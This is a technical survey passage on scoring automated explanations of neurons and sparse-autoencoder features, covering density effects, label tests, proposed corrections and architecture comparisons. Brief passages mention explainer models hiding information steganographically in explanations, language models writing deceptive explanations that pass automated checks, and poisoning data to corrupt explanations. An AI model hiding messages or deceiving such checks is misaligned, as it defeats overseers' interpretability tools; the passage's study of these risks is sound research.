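Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons with a given explanation affect how GPT-2 XL uses the concept in that explanation. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They run it again on the same text, but replace a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

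They did this for groups of neurons as well as single ones. The concepts they chose, such as numbers, verbs and locations, covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. For each concept they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, each with 256 pairs of inputs. They then ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

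On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons. They did better than chance only on numbers. Choosing neurons that were active on the concept's tokens and inactive on others was simpler and worked much better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best fit this pattern accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

The comparison somewhat favours the simpler method, because that method chose neurons using their activations on the test inputs. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, so even a perfect description of a neuron's activations would have failed that test. The result is a good reason not to use these explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation misdescribes what activates its neuron.

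### Missing and extra labels

In 2025 Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two kinds of honest error into tests of the scores themselves. They start with a "pets" neuron that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table compares four possible explanations on these six pictures and six added pictures of furniture. Without the furniture, "animal" would fit every picture and its correlation would be undefined. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

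| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

"Pet" has the same recall as "animal", because both cover everything that activates the neuron. It also has the same precision as "dog" and "cat", because none of the three causes a false alarm. "Pet" scores highest on both IoU and the correlation.

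The general tests start from labels that record which inputs contain the correct concept. The missing-labels test removes half of these labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. In either case the altered labels should score lower than the originals. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a scoring method succeeds on a unit if the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it passes a test if it succeeds on more than 90% of units.

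The tests covered units from vision and language models in eight settings. The top-and-random version uses 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activate the unit most, plus 25 random inputs.

| Scoring method | Missing labels: units whose score fell | Extra labels: units whose score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.83% | 60.26% |
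| Balanced accuracy | 98.65% | 53.67% |
| AUC | 94.96% | 59.18% |
| Recall | 98.66% | 0% |

With uniform sampling, the correlation is sensitive to almost every change. With top-and-random sampling, it is insensitive to extra labels on about 40% of units. Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual measures for detection, do no better on extra labels.

These failures also affect which explanation scores highest. Oikarinen and colleagues scored units whose function they knew, most of them output neurons of classifiers, against the correct concept and many incorrect ones. They measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher, on a scale where 1 means every correct pair outscored every incorrect one and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation scoring reached 0.88 on this measure with uniform sampling but only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

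Oikarinen and colleagues also tested broad explanations that were more realistic than random extra labels. For 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, they replaced each class with the next broader category in a dictionary of word meanings. The top-and-random score detected 70% of these changes, compared with 47% of the changes that added random labels. A likely reason is that each neuron's class makes up only about 0.1% of the images, so the top 0.2% must include images from other classes, many of them closely related. A false alarm on a related image can therefore appear in the top half of the test. The test with random labels probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, but the score still missed 30% of the realistic errors.

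### Why rare units are affected most

In the extra-labels test, the number of wrong labels equals the number of correct ones. If a unit is active on a fraction p of inputs, a random input therefore has a probability p of being a false alarm. The top inputs contain few or none, so the test depends almost entirely on the 25 random inputs. The chance that they include at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

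Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the test on simulated units that each match a concept perfectly. The top-and-random score fell in almost exactly the share of trials that this formula predicts.

| Density | Predicted chance of a false alarm | Trials in which the top-and-random score fell | Trials in which the uniform score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 100% |
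| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 100% |

The failure therefore happens because the random sample is too small. For a 90% chance of including at least one false alarm, the sample needs about 2.3/p random inputs, which is 230 at a density of 1% and 23,000 at 0.01%.

Scoring individual tokens helps, because five random excerpts of 64 tokens give 320 chances to include a false alarm instead of 25. If the false alarms are scattered independently, the test has a 96% chance of including at least one at a density of 1%, a 27% chance at 0.1%, and a 3% chance at 0.01%. Many SAE features are in the lower part of this range, so a standard test would usually not detect that their explanations were twice as broad as they should be.

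Balanced accuracy fails for a different reason, which a larger sample doesn't fix. The extra labels fall on a fraction p/(1 − p) of the inactive inputs, and balanced accuracy gives those inputs half the weight. The score therefore drops by

p / [2(1 − p)]

The drop is 0.056 at a density of 10% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. The false alarms are as numerous as the correct predictions, but they are a tiny share of the inactive inputs. The missing-labels test doesn't have this problem, because removing half the labels always lowers accuracy on the active inputs from 1 to 0.5.

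Uniform sampling did well in these simulations partly because each trial used 500,000 inputs. A small uniform sample would often contain nothing that activates a rare unit. Zhang and Wang point out that their feature for Socrates and Los Angeles might not be active anywhere in a random test set. An explanation that mentions only Socrates would then get perfect accuracy by correctly predicting that the feature is inactive on every input, and so would almost any other explanation of a rare concept.

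### Searching for a high score

A researcher can accidentally select a wrong explanation. Suppose a program writes ten equally good explanations, each with a true score of 0.30, and the test adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 0.45 on average. If the program reports that score instead of testing that explanation again on new text, about a third of it comes from luck.

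Choosing the highest-scoring explanation can also favour one that is too broad. For the "stop" feature, suppose the simulator marks 70% of active tokens correctly from the correct explanation, because it sometimes gets the context wrong, and 95% from the simpler "the word 'stop'". Neither explanation causes false alarms in a typical top-and-random test, so the scores are about √0.70 = 0.84 and √0.95 = 0.97, and the program will choose the broad one. On ordinary text, the correct explanation would still score about 0.84, but the broad one would score about 0.31. Testing the chosen explanation on new top and random excerpts would not reveal the mistake, because they too would rarely contain "stop" where the feature is inactive.

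Zhang and Wang tested which scores could detect deliberately wrong explanations. For 80 synthetic features, they wrote explanations that reversed the high and middle activations but didn't change which inputs activated the feature. Scores based on yes-or-no judgments, including a form of fuzzing, ranked the correct explanation above the reversed one for at most 22 features, since both explanations give the same answer about whether the feature is active. Scores based on predicting activations on a numerical scale did so for 67 features, and asking a model to rank a low, a middle and a high example detected the wrong explanation for all 80.

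These examples were constructed deliberately, so they show which errors a score can miss but not how often explainers make them. The same is true of 2025 research showing that language models can write deceptive explanations that pass automated checks.

An attacker could also leave the scoring method alone and tamper with the data from which a program chooses its explanations. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* that even slight random noise in the images changed the explanations of up to 28% of neurons in the deeper layers of image models. By deliberately altering less than 10% of the images, they could manipulate the explanations of more than 80% of neurons without changing the neurons themselves.

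### Explanations that people can't read

OpenAI also worried that explanations might help the simulator through a code that no person could follow. Atkinson and Feucht call this steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Such an explanation would predict the neuron's activations accurately without helping anyone understand the neuron.

On average, people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which is decent evidence that most of the score came from meaning they could follow. GPT-4 also had little opportunity to develop a code, because OpenAI prompted it to write explanations and did not train it to raise the score. But that preference doesn't rule out hidden information in a small share of explanations, and the result might not hold for an explainer trained directly on the score.

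Human raters can make the same mistakes as the scorer. Many studies show raters only the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only recall, so raters would give "animal" full marks as an explanation of the "pets" neuron, even though it is too broad.

Asking people about a wider range of inputs is expensive, because most inputs have nothing to do with the unit and raters make mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper procedure for vision models. According to the project page, *Beyond Top Activations*, it estimates the correlation between a neuron's activations and raters' judgments of whether the concept is present, at about a fortieth of the usual cost. Such ratings can expose an explanation that is too broad, but they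 would not directly reveal a hidden code. A more direct check would be to have someone reword each explanation without changing its meaning, then score it again. If the score depended on the meaning, it should stay about the same, but a code that depended on the exact wording would be lost.

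## Proposed corrections and baselines

Researchers have proposed changing the test, adjusting the score afterwards, and averaging a dictionary's scores differently. Each proposal addresses a particular confound, and most don't correct for the effect of density on the correlation.

| Proposal | What it is meant to remove | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the score of a shuffled explanation | Credit earned without the right explanation | Control tested |
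| Report the best explanation-free rule | Credit available from the layout | Tested |
| Cut windows at random offsets | The position cue | Tested |
| Copy marks from right items to wrong ones | The mark cues in fuzzing | Derived, not built |
| Report the within-passage correlation | Credit for recognising passages | Tested |
| Convert balanced scores to precision | The artificial share of active passages | Suggested |
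| Replace the measure of agreement | Blindness to over-broad explanations | Tested |
| Weight a non-uniform sample | The bias towards top activations | Tested on image models |
| Divide by an attainable score | Differences in how activations vary | Suggested |
| Match units on density | Differences in firing rate | Tested within dictionaries |
| Weight scores by firing rate | The small influence of common features | Suggested; a relative tested |

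### Subtracting the score of a shuffled explanation

One correction is to score each unit twice on the same passages, once with its own explanation and once with an explanation written for another unit, and subtract the second score from the first. If a simulator tends to predict high values on unusual words whatever the explanation, the effect on the two scores roughly cancels out.

*CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating explanations of image models, includes a similar comparison on 50 output neurons with known labels. Correct explanations consistently scored high, and randomly chosen ones scored low. For language models, Chen found that shuffling the explanations cut Jev's balanced accuracy on detection from 0.803 to 0.504, about chance. Jev's simulation scores with shuffled explanations were also close to zero, so subtracting them would change little.

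Subtracting the score of an unrelated explanation doesn't remove the effect of density either. With such an explanation, a simulator is about as likely to flag an inactive token as an active one. The correlation is proportional to the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is close to zero at every density, and subtracting it barely changes the original score. A simulator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% still scores about 0.83 on a unit with a density of 10% and about 0.24 on one with a density of 0.1%.

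The control is more useful when a unit can score higher simply by being active. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to audit predictions about clinical trials, scores units on passages written to fit their names. On passages written for a different unit's name, neurons and random directions still scored 36–66%, because they were active on almost any text, while SAE features scored 2–4%. Without the control, the neurons and random directions would have seemed much better explained than they were.

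Shuffling can also exaggerate how much an explanation contributes. For the small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's windows, subtracting the shuffled score would attribute about 0.36 to the explanations, but training the same architecture without explanations lowered the score by only 0.09.

### Reporting the best explanation-free rule

Chen recommends choosing a set of explanation-free rules in advance and reporting the best rule's score beside the simulator's. The simulator's score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the rule's and falls to the rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. Comparing the simulator with the rule can reveal a problem that shuffling alone misses. On Neuronpedia's centred windows, for example, Jev's score depended almost entirely on having the right explanation but was still lower than the centre rule's.

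For fuzzing, Chen derives the highest balanced accuracy that any rule can reach from the marks alone:

highest balanced accuracy = (1 + D)/2

D is the total variation distance between the marks on right and wrong items, which is the largest difference in how often any set of mark patterns occurs in the two groups. For example, if 90% of right items but 20% of wrong ones have at most two marks, D is at least 0.7, and a rule that accepts items with at most two marks scores 0.85. Chen proposes giving each wrong item the mark positions of a randomly chosen right item for the same feature. D would then be zero on average, and no rule based on the marks alone could beat 0.5. A model could still reject many wrong items because the passage has nothing to do with the explanation. Nobody has yet scored a model on items built this way.

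Chen built simulation windows without the position cue. A first attempt joined four stored snippets into a longer passage, but this only moved the cue. A rule that flagged the centre of each snippet scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476. Chen then ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and cut 64-token windows in which the strongest activation was equally likely to fall at any position. Each of 49 features had about five of these windows and five random ones. A rule that flagged the same position for every feature scored only 0.015, even when the best position was chosen after seeing the results.

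| Simulator | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation | Features on which the real one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (commercial) | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (open) | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

Both simulators clearly use the explanations. Chen also compared them with a predictor that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature. It scored 0.171, which Jev beat on 38 features and Llama on only 25. This is a harsh standard, because no real rule can use the true activations. Some of the 0.171 is also due to chance. If a feature is active on one token in each of five windows, a position that coincides with one of those tokens scores about 0.13.

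Anyone rebuilding such windows has to include the marker token that opens a text. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's snippets, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 with the marker and 0.082 without it. In the latter case, the first real token's activation vector was about 29 times the usual length, and that token accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. Omitting the marker would have created a new position cue at the start of every window.

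Random offsets don't equalise the density of active tokens. Half of the windows contain the feature by design, so active tokens are still far more common than in ordinary text, and features that are active in bursts are still tested on text with a higher share of active tokens.

### Reporting the within-passage correlation

The within-passage correlation compares only deviations from each passage's mean, so it removes credit for recognising which passages are the top ones. On the windows with random offsets, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from within passages, so little of that score depended on recognising the top passages. On OpenAI's neurons, Jev's lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 0.037 to 0.022 by this measure.

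Subtracting the mean does not remove the position cue, since the centre rule also makes different predictions for different tokens in a passage. It does not remove the effect of density either. If a unit has an activation of 1 on one token in 64 and 0 on the rest, subtracting the mean gives 0.98 and −0.02, and the correlation hardly changes.

The within-passage correlation also does not measure how well an explanation predicts which passages activate a unit. A unit that is equally active on every token of French passages and inactive elsewhere has no variation within passages, so its within-passage correlation is undefined, even though "French text" would be a perfect explanation. Chen therefore recommends reporting this correlation in addition to the ordinary score.

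### What balanced test sets hide

A model with 80% hits and 5% false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 at any density, but its precision is not constant. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula, where p is now the share of passages that activate the unit:

precision = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

The table applies it to 10,000 passages of ordinary text.

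| Passages that activate the unit | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 0.875 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 0.875 |

Someone using the explanation to find passages that activate the unit would be right four times out of five in the first case and almost always wrong in the second.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that precision-based summaries depend on how common positive cases are, while summaries based on hit and false-alarm rates do not. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early abnormal growths in the oesophagus, notes that balanced accuracy can overestimate clinical usefulness for the same reason.

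Some evaluations of SAE features still use balanced tests. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores each explanation on four active and four inactive passages and takes the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. A model with a 5% false-alarm rate would make no false alarms on the four inactive passages 81% of the time.

Plain accuracy, which SAEBench uses according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), doesn't solve the problem because it depends on the mixture of passages in the test. On ordinary text, always answering "inactive" would be 99.9% accurate for the rarer unit in the table.

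A better option is to measure h and f on a balanced test, measure p on ordinary text, and calculate the precision. Lucia Quirke, who worked on the binary SAEs, has similarly suggested reporting unbalanced accuracy at each feature's real firing rate, perhaps after calibrating the model to use that rate.

The false-alarm rate f is hard to measure precisely enough. If a model makes no false alarms on 100 inactive passages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). With a hit rate of 80%, the precision for a unit active on 0.1% of passages could then be anywhere from 2.6% to 100%. Showing that precision is at least 50% would take about 3,700 inactive passages with no false alarms.

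### Choosing a different measure

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring explanations. Correlation with uniform sampling passed both the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, as did F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Cosine similarity is the correlation without the step of subtracting the means:

cosine = Σsᵢtᵢ / √(Σsᵢ² × Σtᵢ²)

AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall when inputs are ranked by predicted activation. Random predictions score about p, the density, which is the fraction of inputs that activate the unit, because a random selection of inputs contains about the same fraction of active ones.

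The next table shows these measures for on/off units and a simulator with an 80% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate. The last column gives the average result from the test on units with known functions, where 1 means every correct explanation outscored every incorrect one.

| Measure | Density 10% | Density 1% | Density 0.1% | Result on known units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
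| Cosine similarity | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.80 |

All the measures that passed the tests fall steeply with density, while balanced accuracy stays constant but often misses explanations that are too broad. This is because making a rare unit's explanation twice as broad as it should be barely changes f, so any measure that depends smoothly on h and f alone barely changes either. To detect the mistake, a measure has to compare the number of false alarms with the number of correct flags, and that comparison depends on density.

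Among the measures that passed, cosine similarity is the least suitable for dense units. If a unit is active on 90% of tokens, flagging a random half of all tokens gives a cosine similarity of 0.67 and a correlation of about 0. Flagging every token raises the cosine similarity to 0.95. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that this measure is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. They think measures such as F1 did somewhat worse on the known units because treating activations as on or off loses information.

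There are two obvious ways to correct AUPRC for its chance level, and they can disagree. Rescaling it so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 gives 0.71 for the unit with a density of 10% and 0.06 for the one with a density of 0.1%. Dividing by the chance level instead gives 7 for the denser unit and 60 for the sparser one. The two corrections rank the units' explanations in opposite orders, even though the simulator's error rates are the same for both units.

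### Weighted samples for human raters

Human evaluation has the same sampling problem as simulation. In their study of crowd-sourced ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues solve this with importance sampling. They show raters informative images more often than uniform sampling would, then give those images less weight. An image that is 100 times as likely to be sampled counts for a hundredth as much.

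Images are most informative when the neuron is strongly active and the concept is present. Nobody knows in advance which images contain the concept, so the researchers estimate this with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They multiply the standardised estimate by the standardised activation and use the size of the product to set the probability of choosing the image. A small constant gives every image some chance of selection. This procedure needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach a similar error.

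Rater mistakes are the other difficulty. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong label about 13% of the time. For an on/off neuron that perfectly matches a concept present in 0.1% of images, that error rate alone would reduce the correlation from 1 to about 0.07, because nearly every "yes" would be a mistake.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, one "yes" rating raises the probability to about 6%, and two raise it to about 31%. Using SigLIP's estimates as the prior reduced the number of ratings needed by roughly another factor of five. Together the two methods cut the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations from $108,000 to $720.

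The method removes the bias towards top activations while still estimating the correlation over all images. However, it depends on SigLIP being a reasonable guide to which images contain the concept. If SigLIP misses one, that image will rarely enter the sample, and when it does, its large weight can make the estimate unstable. The study covers only neurons in two image classifiers.

The same idea could replace top-and-random sampling for language models. A program could choose strongly activating passages with known probabilities and weight them accordingly. For the unit with a density of 0.1%, this would lower the score from 0.79 on the mixed test to about 0.24, its score on ordinary text. The lower score correctly measures how well the explanation predicts activations on ordinary text, but it restores the full penalty for the unit's rarity.

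### Dividing by an attainable score

If a unit's activations vary a lot in strength, a simulator that flags exactly the active tokens, with the same value for each, will score well below 1. This is the attainable score for a predictor given only whether the unit is on, and dividing the unit's score by it would correct for the variation in strength. If two low-density units both score 0.40, the one with an attainable score of 0.71 would have a corrected score of 0.56, and the one with an attainable score of 0.45 would have a corrected score of 0.89.

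The correction does not solve the false-alarm problem. When the simulator detects weak and strong activations equally often, its score is the on/off score multiplied by this attainable score. Dividing by the attainable score therefore gives back the on/off score, which still falls as density falls if the error rates are fixed.

The corrected score can also exceed 1 if a simulator flags only the strongest activations. In the earlier example with one very large activation, flagging only the token with that activation scored 0.96, while flagging every active token scored 0.57, so the corrected score is 0.96/0.57, or 1.68.

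A more ambitious version would divide by the best score that any one-sentence explanation could achieve. This would measure the quality of the explanation, but it would hide the fact that some units are easier to describe than others. If a polysemantic neuron could reach at most 0.60 and a simpler feature 0.90, an explanation scoring 0.30 on the neuron and one scoring 0.45 on the feature would both get 0.50.

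### Matching on density and weighting by firing rate

Another approach is to compare only units with similar densities. Zhang and Wang did this within dictionaries, to check whether dominant features are less interpretable merely because they are active more often. In their test, a model reads the explanation and ranks three examples by activation, so random guessing produces the correct order one time in six. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The average gap persisted when they matched features by firing frequency, so frequency alone doesn't explain it.

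Matching units by sparsity is harder when they are of different kinds. If most neurons are dense and most SAE features are sparse, the matched pairs will consist of unusually sparse neurons and unusually dense features, which may represent neither group well. Researchers can make neurons sparser by keeping only the few most strongly active on each token, as Paulo and colleagues did, but that changes the units being compared.

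Matching the average density of each set is not enough either. *SAE-Audit* keeps the 24 largest activations per token for SAE features and random directions, and the two largest for neurons, which leaves about the same fraction of each set active. But the neurons and random directions in its test were still active on almost any passage. Matching therefore has to use each unit's own density, preferably measured over both tokens and passages, because burstiness affects the two measurements differently.

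Quirke's other suggestion is to weight each feature's score by its firing rate when averaging over a dictionary, so that a dictionary can't get a good average while hiding many unrelated meanings in a few common features. If feature i has density pᵢ and score rᵢ, the weighted average is

weighted score = Σpᵢrᵢ / Σpᵢ

The denominator of the weighted average is the dictionary's average L0. The weighted average is therefore the expected score of the feature behind a nonzero activation chosen at random from a large text. For example, if a dictionary has one feature that is active on 97% of tokens and scores 0.20, and three features that are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.80, the plain average is 0.65 and the weighted average is 0.22.

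Weighting changes how much each score counts, which can reverse a comparison, but it doesn't correct any individual score for density. Zhang and Wang tested a related idea by dividing features into four groups by their share of total activation and reporting results for each group. TopK SAEs scored 3.5 percentage points higher than Gated SAEs when all four groups counted equally, but 1.6 points lower in the most dominant group. The Gated SAEs also had high L0s, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two designs, but it shows how much the result can depend on the weights.

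### Can a correction remove density and keep simplicity?

An architecture that separates concepts will usually produce sparser units, so a correction that treats all differences in density as unfair can remove the improvement it was meant to measure. Suppose a neuron responds to five unrelated concepts, each present on 1% of tokens, and an SAE replaces it with five features that respond to one concept each. The neuron's explanation mentions only one of them. The simulator flags 80% of the tokens that fit an explanation and 1% of all others.

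Each SAE feature then scores 0.59 on ordinary text and the neuron scores 0.26. Matching on density would compare the features with neurons that are also active on 1% of tokens. If those neurons respond to a single concept, they will score 0.59 too, and the comparison will not show the benefit of separating the concepts.

A more promising correction is to estimate h and f for every unit, then calculate what each unit would score at the same reference density. At a reference density of 1%, the neuron in the example scores 0.15, because its explanation misses most of its activity, while each feature still scores 0.59. Two single-concept units with the same h and f would get the same score even if one were active a hundred times as often as the other. In principle, this correction can remove the arithmetic effect of density without removing a real difference in simplicity, but it has not been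 tested.

Which explanation scores higher can depend on the reference density. Suppose one explanation has a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and another has a 60% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. At a density of 10%, the first scores higher, 0.85 to 0.75, but at 0.1% the second does, 0.47 to 0.19. Reporting scores at several densities would be safer than choosing one. Measuring very low false-alarm rates would still require large tests. No correction of this kind removes the variation that van der Ben and colleagues found between corpora and between random draws of examples.

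Standardising the test also can't show why a unit became simpler. If a threshold removed four of the neuron's five concepts, the neuron's score at the reference density would rise from 0.15 to 0.59, whether the threshold was part of the network or a researcher applied it only for scoring. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look at what the rest of the network receives.

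## Comparisons of neurons, dictionaries and model architectures

Since OpenAI's experiment with activation functions, several studies have used explanation scores to compare neurons with dictionary features, or one architecture with another. The new kind of unit has usually scored higher, but none of the studies below compared units of equal density or controlled for how much a unit's activations vary in strength. Some researchers now compare networks without explanation scores, by counting the parts a network needs for a task or measuring what each neuron adds to the output.

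### Dictionaries against neurons in 2023

The 2023 experiment on Pythia-70M compared SAE features with neurons, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). GPT-4 explained 40 to 150 units of each kind, and GPT-3.5 simulated their activations on five top-activating and five random passages of web text. In the MLP layer, the SAE features had the highest mean score. The first 30 or so PCA directions were also highly interpretable, but the other two thousand were no more interpretable than neurons.

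Some low scores came from poor explanations. One SAE feature scored 0.38 with an explanation about the dollar sign, although the feature was also active on "£" and "€". The explanation "currency symbols" would probably have scored higher.

The experimenters also gave neurons and random directions a ReLU and a negative bias proportional to those of the SAE features. This raised their scores slightly at most. The earlier calculation for a normally distributed unit gave a much larger rise, from 0.27 to 0.73, but it assumed a simulator that flags exactly the strongest tokens. An explanation of a random direction is unlikely to identify those tokens, so removing the weaker activations helps little. Thresholds alone therefore probably don't explain the SAE features' lead in that layer, although the experimenters didn't match densities. Thresholds did matter on the random passages of ordinary text,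 where the SAE features' explanations were almost useless for predicting activations without the biases.

The experimenters repeated the test on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. SAE features scored higher than every other kind of unit on the top passages and on the random passages when each set was scored separately. On all ten passages together, they scored no higher than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Some of those coordinates stay active through whole passages, so recognising those passages can raise a simulator's score much more than it can for sparser units. Scoring all ten passages together therefore hid an advantage of the SAE features in this case.

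### CRATE against GPT-2

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, changed the network itself. Their architecture, CRATE, replaces each MLP with two steps of a sparse-coding algorithm. If Z is a token's vector and D is a learned dictionary, the steps are

A₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀZ − ηλ)

A₂ = ReLU(A₁ − ηDᵀ(DA₁ − Z) − ηλ)

with η and λ both set to 0.1. The first step measures how well Z matches each dictionary entry and subtracts a small threshold. The next step compares DA₁ with Z, adjusts the activations to reduce the error, and subtracts the threshold again. The scored units are the entries of A₂, and the next layer receives DA₂.

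Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2 models of five sizes on the Pile. Mistral-7B wrote the explanations and Llama 2 7B simulated the activations. They scored the explanations on 64-token excerpts with OpenAI's top-and-random and random-only tests, and on 8-token excerpts with a test modelled on Anthropic's method. Each cell gives CRATE's mean correlation first and GPT-2's second.

| Layers | Top-and-random | Random-only | 8-token excerpts |
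|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 / 0.088 | 0.048 / 0.089 | 0.101 / 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.081 / 0.042 | 0.070 / 0.020 | 0.114 / 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.091 / 0.036 | 0.084 / 0.014 | 0.112 / 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.080 / 0.054 | 0.064 / 0.031 | 0.104 / 0.085 |
| 12 | 0.068 / 0.063 | 0.051 / 0.027 | 0.089 / 0.087 |

The paper's advertised gain of up to 103% comes from the six-layer models on the random-only test, where the score rose by 0.032. The three-layer models show a gain of over 500% on the same test, but only because GPT-2's score there is close to zero. Percentages are a poor way to compare correlations this small. With one layer, GPT-2 scored higher on every test.

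Although CRATE is meant to produce sparse representations, Bai and Ma found that its scored activations were denser than GPT-2's. This could explain part of CRATE's lead over GPT-2, because a simulator with fixed error rates scores higher on denser units in ordinary text. Our earlier simulator, with 80% hits and 1% false alarms, scored 0.24 higher at a density of 10% than at 1% on ordinary text, but 0.05 higher on a mixed test. CRATE's lead in the 12-layer models was likewise larger on random-only text (92%) than on the mixture (7%).

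Bai and Ma instead take the larger gap on random text as a sign that CRATE's units avoid responding to irrelevant tokens. Both explanations could be partly right, and only a comparison at equal density would separate them. In a passage they cut from the paper but left in its source files, they reported that less sparse units tended to score higher in the models with one to three layers, and suspected a bias in OpenAI's method. They saw no strong relationship in the 6- and 12-layer models, so density may not account for the 103%.

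For the 12-layer models, they also left out GPT-2 neurons that never activated in the random excerpts, so GPT-2's random-only average covers its more active neurons.

The choice of simulator also affected the comparison. Bai and Ma repeated the top-and-random test on the smaller models with Llama 2 70B as the simulator and explanations from GPT-3.5. Averaged over layers, CRATE's lead fell from 0.034 with the 7B simulator to 0.002 with the 70B one in the two-layer models, and from 0.046 to 0.016 in the three-layer models. It hardly changed in the six-layer models. Much of the lead in the two- and three-layer models may therefore have arisen because the weaker simulator applied the explanations of GPT-2's neurons badly.

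Excerpt length can reverse the ranking of two sets of units. Bai and Ma trained SAEs on CRATE's own activations and scored the resulting features. In the three-layer model, the SAE features averaged 0.061 on the top-and-random test, below the 0.091 of CRATE's ordinary units. With 8-token excerpts, the SAE features averaged 0.164 and the ordinary units 0.112. Only 5 of the 47 short excerpts are random, and 10 of the others are three tokens long. If each non-random excerpt contains one active token, 13% of the tokens in this test are active, against 0.8% in a 640-token test with one active token in each of its five top excerpts. Our simulator with fixed error rates would score 0.84 on the short excerpts and 0.56 on the long ones. Shorter excerpts raise the score of a sparse feature much more than that of a unit that is active across whole passages.

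The explanation for one CRATE unit, about gene regulation and cancer, scored 0.44, which is very high for this study. The unit is at least faintly active on most tokens of its top excerpts, which are biomedical text, and inactive on most tokens of the random excerpts. A simulator could therefore get much of that score by recognising biomedical passages.

The comparison is harder on CRATE in one respect. In GPT-2, information can bypass the MLP neurons through the residual stream. In CRATE, everything a layer passes on goes through the scored activations, so less of its complexity can go unscored. CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. To check whether worse prediction goes with higher scores, Bai and Ma tested CRATE halfway through training and found a slightly lower score (0.066 against 0.068), but they didn't compare CRATE with a GPT-2 model of equal loss.

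### JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compares three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold θ for each feature, output zero below it and keep the full value above it. TopK SAEs also keep the full value of the activations they select. Gated SAEs decide which features are active in a separate calculation, but with shared weights they are mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs. All three therefore output the full value of an active feature rather than only its excess over a threshold, so this can't be a source of differences in the shape of their activations.

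Gemini Flash explained and simulated 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. The mean correlation rose slightly from Gated to JumpReLU SAEs, but scores varied much more within each type. Gemini simulated each feature on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, though without seeing the activations. An explanation that fitted only those passages would therefore not have scored any lower. The passages were all drawn from a list of texts that activated the feature to different degrees, so the test probably included little text on unrelated subjects, where false positives would appear.

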